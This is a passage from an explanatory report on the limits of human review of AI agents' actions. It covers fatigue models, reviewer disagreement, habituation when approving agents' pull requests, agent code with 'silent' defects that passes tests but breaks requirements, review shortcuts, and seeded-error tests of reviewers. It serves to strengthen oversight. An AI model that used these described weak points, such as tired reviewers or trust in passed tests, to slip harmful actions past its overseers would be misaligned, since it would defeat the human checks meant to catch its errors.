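If every change led to a full review, the backlog might never clear. Suppose 5% of the invented company's 600 reviewed agents change significantly each month. That adds about seven reviews a week to the 12 for new agents, which exceeds the company's capacity of 18. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish between changes that cancel an agent's clearance, changes that require only a partial retest, and changes that have no effect on clearance. A payment agent that gains access to a second bank account would go back into the queue for a full review, while a notes agent with a new document template could keep its clearance.

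## Whether reviewers stay accurate as their load grows

A workload calculation assumes that reviewers are as accurate on their seventieth review of the day as on their first. In the invented fleet, 14 event reviewers share 1,000 escalated actions a day, about 71 each, and the company chose that number by considering only whether they could finish on time. If reviewers start to miss errors after 25 reviews, the same queue may need nearly three times as many people, but if they stay accurate all day, the extra hires would make little difference. The READY method also assumes that human review succeeds equally often however many cases there are, so it doesn't settle the question.

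### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares two programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. One sends the reviewer five actions a day and the other sends 500. The program that sends 500 sounds safer, but a reviewer who has already approved 300 harmless requests may approve a dangerous one without reading it. Turan models this with a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

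$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\times\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr)$$

Here ℓ is the number of reviews the person has done, and *C* is the number they can do before they tire. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or installing software, and deliberately included many that are hard to judge. Turan classed 42 as safe and 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Simple rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. In the simulation, actions below a threshold ran without review, and the reviewer checked the rest.

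| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more actions for review can do harm in this model because each safe action tires the reviewer a little before the next dangerous one. Escalating too few is also dangerous, since an unreviewed dangerous action always gets through.

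But Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it. A best escalation rate below 100% is to be expected if accuracy falls with every review past a limit, and Turan presents the result as a property of a plausible model, not a finding about people. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, so the real figures could be worse. Turan knew of no study that had measured how accuracy changes with the number of reviews for people who review agents' actions.

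The simulation gives all 125 actions to one person. If five people took 25 each, none of them would reach the point where reliability falls, and escalating everything would be the safest policy. The best escalation rate therefore depends on how many reviewers the company has.

### What the model would mean for the invented fleet

Turan's formula has no term for recovery, so applying it to a working day means assuming that reviewers start fresh each morning and tire until they go home. Suppose *C* is 25 and that 20 of the 1,000 actions escalated each day are harmful.

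| Event reviewers | Reviews each per day | Average reliability | Harmful actions missed per day, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 71 | 70% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 87% | 2.6 |
| 25 | 40 | 94% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 25 | 100% | 0 |

With 14 reviewers, each person does 25 reviews at full reliability, 40 at declining reliability and about six at 20% reliability. Adding six reviewers would prevent more than half of the misses. Going from 25 reviewers to 40 would prevent only about one more miss a day.

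A thousand reviews take 50 hours whether 14 people or 40 do them. With 40, each person would review for 75 minutes a day and could spend the rest of the day on other work. A company that already employs 40 accountants might find it easier to share the reviews among them than to hire 26 specialists.

The result depends heavily on *C*, which nobody has measured. If reviewers tired after ten reviews, the company would need 100 people to keep everyone within the limit, and if they tired after 50, it would need 20. The result depends just as much on how well reviewers recover. If a lunch break restored them completely, the original 14 would each do 35 or 36 reviews before it and as many after it, at an average reliability of about 97%. Breaks cost much less than hiring 26 more people, so the company should first find out whether they work.

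The company could also keep its 14 reviewers and escalate fewer actions. At 25 reviews each, they could check 350 actions a day without tiring, and the other 650 would go ahead unreviewed. In the model, reviewing all 1,000 catches 14 of the 20 harmful actions, so reviewing 350 is better only if the company's risk score places more than 14 of the 20 among those 350.

### When reviewers disagree about what is risky

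Reviewers can also disagree when they aren't tired. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. If they were real reviewers, the pragmatic one would stop 38 actions and the cautious one 80.

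The personas are a poor substitute for people. Turan built in some disagreement by giving them different attitudes to risk, and colleagues who work from the same written rules might agree much more often. A company can check how often its own reviewers agree by having two of them judge the same 50 actions each day without seeing each other's answers. At three minutes each, the extra reviews take 2.5 hours a day. If the two often disagree, the company should clarify its rules before concluding that anyone is inaccurate, because a "missed error" may be only a difference of opinion.

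### Rising approval of agents' code

The closest evidence on real reviewers comes from software development. Coding agents submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that someone can review before merging them into the program. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on GitHub. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

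Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones and found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. They also sorted the reviews into ten levels of experience. From the lowest level to the highest, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where people look less carefully after approving many changes without trouble.

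In the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written ones fell from 37.8% to 29.1% by June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. But better agents would produce the same contrast, because even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve more of their pull requests. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

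Their main argument against this explanation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. The drop in comments is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write.

The reviewers in this study averaged 29 reviews of agents' work each in seven months, a far lighter load than the 71 a day that reviewers do at the invented company. The study can therefore show what happens as people get used to agents, but not what happens after many reviews in one day.

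Other data on pull requests are more encouraging. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people, and interprets this as more active review. These results are compatible with the findings of Yu and colleagues, because a project can review more of its agents' changes while its most experienced reviewers read each one less closely.

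### Errors that people miss before they tire

An experiment with known errors can show whether a reviewer missed something, which approval rates can't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each round of three tasks, the agent's code was correct once, failed the automatic checks once, and had a "silent" defect once, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a stated requirement. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

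Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and they misread that evidence in five of those. A record that a reviewer opened the file and ran a test is therefore weak evidence of a good review.

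Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary the workload, so their experiment can't show how accuracy changes as the load grows. But participants fixed only 28% of the silent defects in the first round, which was three tasks long, and this casts doubt on Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. If fresh reviewers in the invented fleet caught 60% of harmful actions, and their accuracy fell with load in the same proportion as in Turan's formula, 14 reviewers would catch 42% and 40 would catch 60%. Hiring more than 40 wouldn't raise the catch rate, but training might. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six.

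Reviewers may also need more time than the company allows. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect. But if careful event reviews took six minutes instead of three, the invented company's offered load would rise from five to ten, and it would need 26 event reviewers before allowing for fatigue.

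### Shortcuts and fading skills

People who can't read everything find ways to read less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described four shortcuts:

- They judged an agent's work by the plan it had written beforehand.
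- They accepted code because it passed its tests.
- They skimmed summaries and file lists for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the technology themselves.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a reviewer who relied on passed tests would have missed every silent defect. In interviews, some developers were more careful when the stakes were higher, and one read every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another said that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

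Developers in the interviews also felt they had to review everything again after asking an agent for a correction, because the agent might have changed something else. A count of escalations would leave out these repeat reviews. If the invented company's reviewers sent back 20% of actions once, they would do 1,200 reviews a day instead of 1,000, or about 86 each.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills it requires. The paper builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare case that needs them. An accountant who approves an agent's invoices for two years may become slower to notice a strange one.

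A night's sleep relieves fatigue but won't restore a lost skill. Hiring new reviewers won't solve the problem for long if they lose their skills in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. If each event reviewer in the invented company spent half an hour of their five duty hours on such practice, the company would need 16 people instead of 14 to fill its seven posts.

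They argue from earlier research, not a new experiment, and discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a long series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. These are reasons why adapting may be hard, but they don't show that people can't adapt. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Feedback may have taught them what to check, although they had also had more practice by then.

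### A company where output doubled

If heavier loads badly damaged reviewers' judgement, a company that suddenly produced far more code should release more broken code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month.

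The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, but He and colleagues found no clear sign of worse code. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after AI-written code was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%, which would be unexpected if reviewers were approving everything.

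These results are a serious challenge to the idea that doubling the load must lead to disaster. They are a weaker test of tired reviewers, though, because the company transferred much of the reviewing to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

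The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times. People looked at a smaller share of the pull requests, so the number each reviewer checked probably rose by only about 60%. Most of the added human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month both before and after, so few reviewers can have been near the limit of what a person can read.

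The share of pull requests that people reviewed is weak evidence of how carefully they reviewed them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a merged pull request as human-reviewed if anyone except its author reviewed it within eight weeks, whether that person spent an hour reading it or approved it with one click. By that measure, people reviewed 71.4% of the AI pull requests in its sample from October 2025 and 66.5% of those from November.

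A flat revert rate shows that reviewers did not let through large numbers of changes that broke the product immediately, because their colleagues would have had to undo them. But developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to remove it instead of repairing it.

Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious defect, and the share of these that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 70%. The share of changes that reach the product with a serious defect then triples, from 0.5% to 1.5%. If developers revert one in five of those, and also revert 1% of changes for unrelated reasons, the revert rate rises only from 1.1% to 1.3%. A drop in unrelated reverts from 1% to 0.8% would hide that rise.

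AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people missed, or the agents may have made fewer errors. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out some loss of quality. A count of reversals would be even less informative for the invented company's payment agents, because the company can recall a payment for only five minutes.

### Measuring a company's own curve

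A company can test its own reviewers by planting errors and recording which ones each reviewer catches and how many reviews that person had already done that day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Unlike an approval rate, the result doesn't change just because the agents get better, since the company decides how many errors to plant.

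Airports and clinical laboratories have long used similar tests. Software at airport checkpoints can insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener reports them. Clinical laboratories analyse samples whose correct results are known to an outside organisation. Screeners learn that an image was a test only after responding, but laboratory staff can often recognise a test sample and may take extra care with it. A company that wants to measure ordinary performance should therefore mix its planted errors into the normal queue.

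In the invented fleet, an accountant could plant a wrong action by copying a real invoice and changing the supplier's bank details, or by raising a payment above the contract price. Two experts should agree that each planted action is wrong, so that the test doesn't count a difference of opinion as a miss. The payment system must also recognise and block these actions, even if a reviewer approves them.

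If the company plants one error per reviewer per day for 20 working days, it gets 280 tests and adds 1.4% to the workload. If it places the errors at random points in the day, about 99 will fall among reviewers' first 25 reviews of the day, 99 among the next 25 and 83 among the last 21. That is enough to estimate the catch rate in each part of the day to within about ten percentage points. The table shows the averages that Turan's formula predicts, followed by two other results the company might get.

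| Possible result | Reviews 1–25 | Reviews 26–50 | Reviews 51–71 | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, with *C* at 25 | 100% | 74% | 30% | Breaks, or more people with fewer reviews each |
| Accurate all day | 90% | 89% | 90% | No change in headcount |
| Inaccurate from the start | 60% | 61% | 58% | Training, more time per review or clearer evidence |

A decline in accuracy during the day wouldn't prove that the number of reviews caused it. Reviewers might be tired from other work, or harder cases might arrive in the afternoon. To separate these effects, the company could randomly pick two reviewers each day to do only 25 reviews, spread over the whole day, while the other 12 do about 79 each. If the two with light loads catch a larger share of their planted errors in the afternoon, the load is the likely reason.

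The test may also make reviewers more alert than usual, because they may look harder when they find errors more often. If 20 of the invented fleet's 1,000 daily reviews are harmful, planting 14 more raises the share from 2% to about 3.4%. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That comparison rests on very few people, only six in the smaller group. The company could keep planting a few errors permanently, so that the catch rate it measures still applies after the first 20 days.

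A reviewer could achieve a high catch rate by rejecting everything, so the company also has to count how often reviewers stop harmless actions. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. At that load, a seeded-error test would probably measure how well people judge difficult cases more than how quickly they tire.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge individual performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might warn each other about planted errors or send every doubtful case to a colleague. The company could reduce this risk by telling reviewers that it tests them, showing each person their own results privately, and giving managers only the average result for each part of the day.
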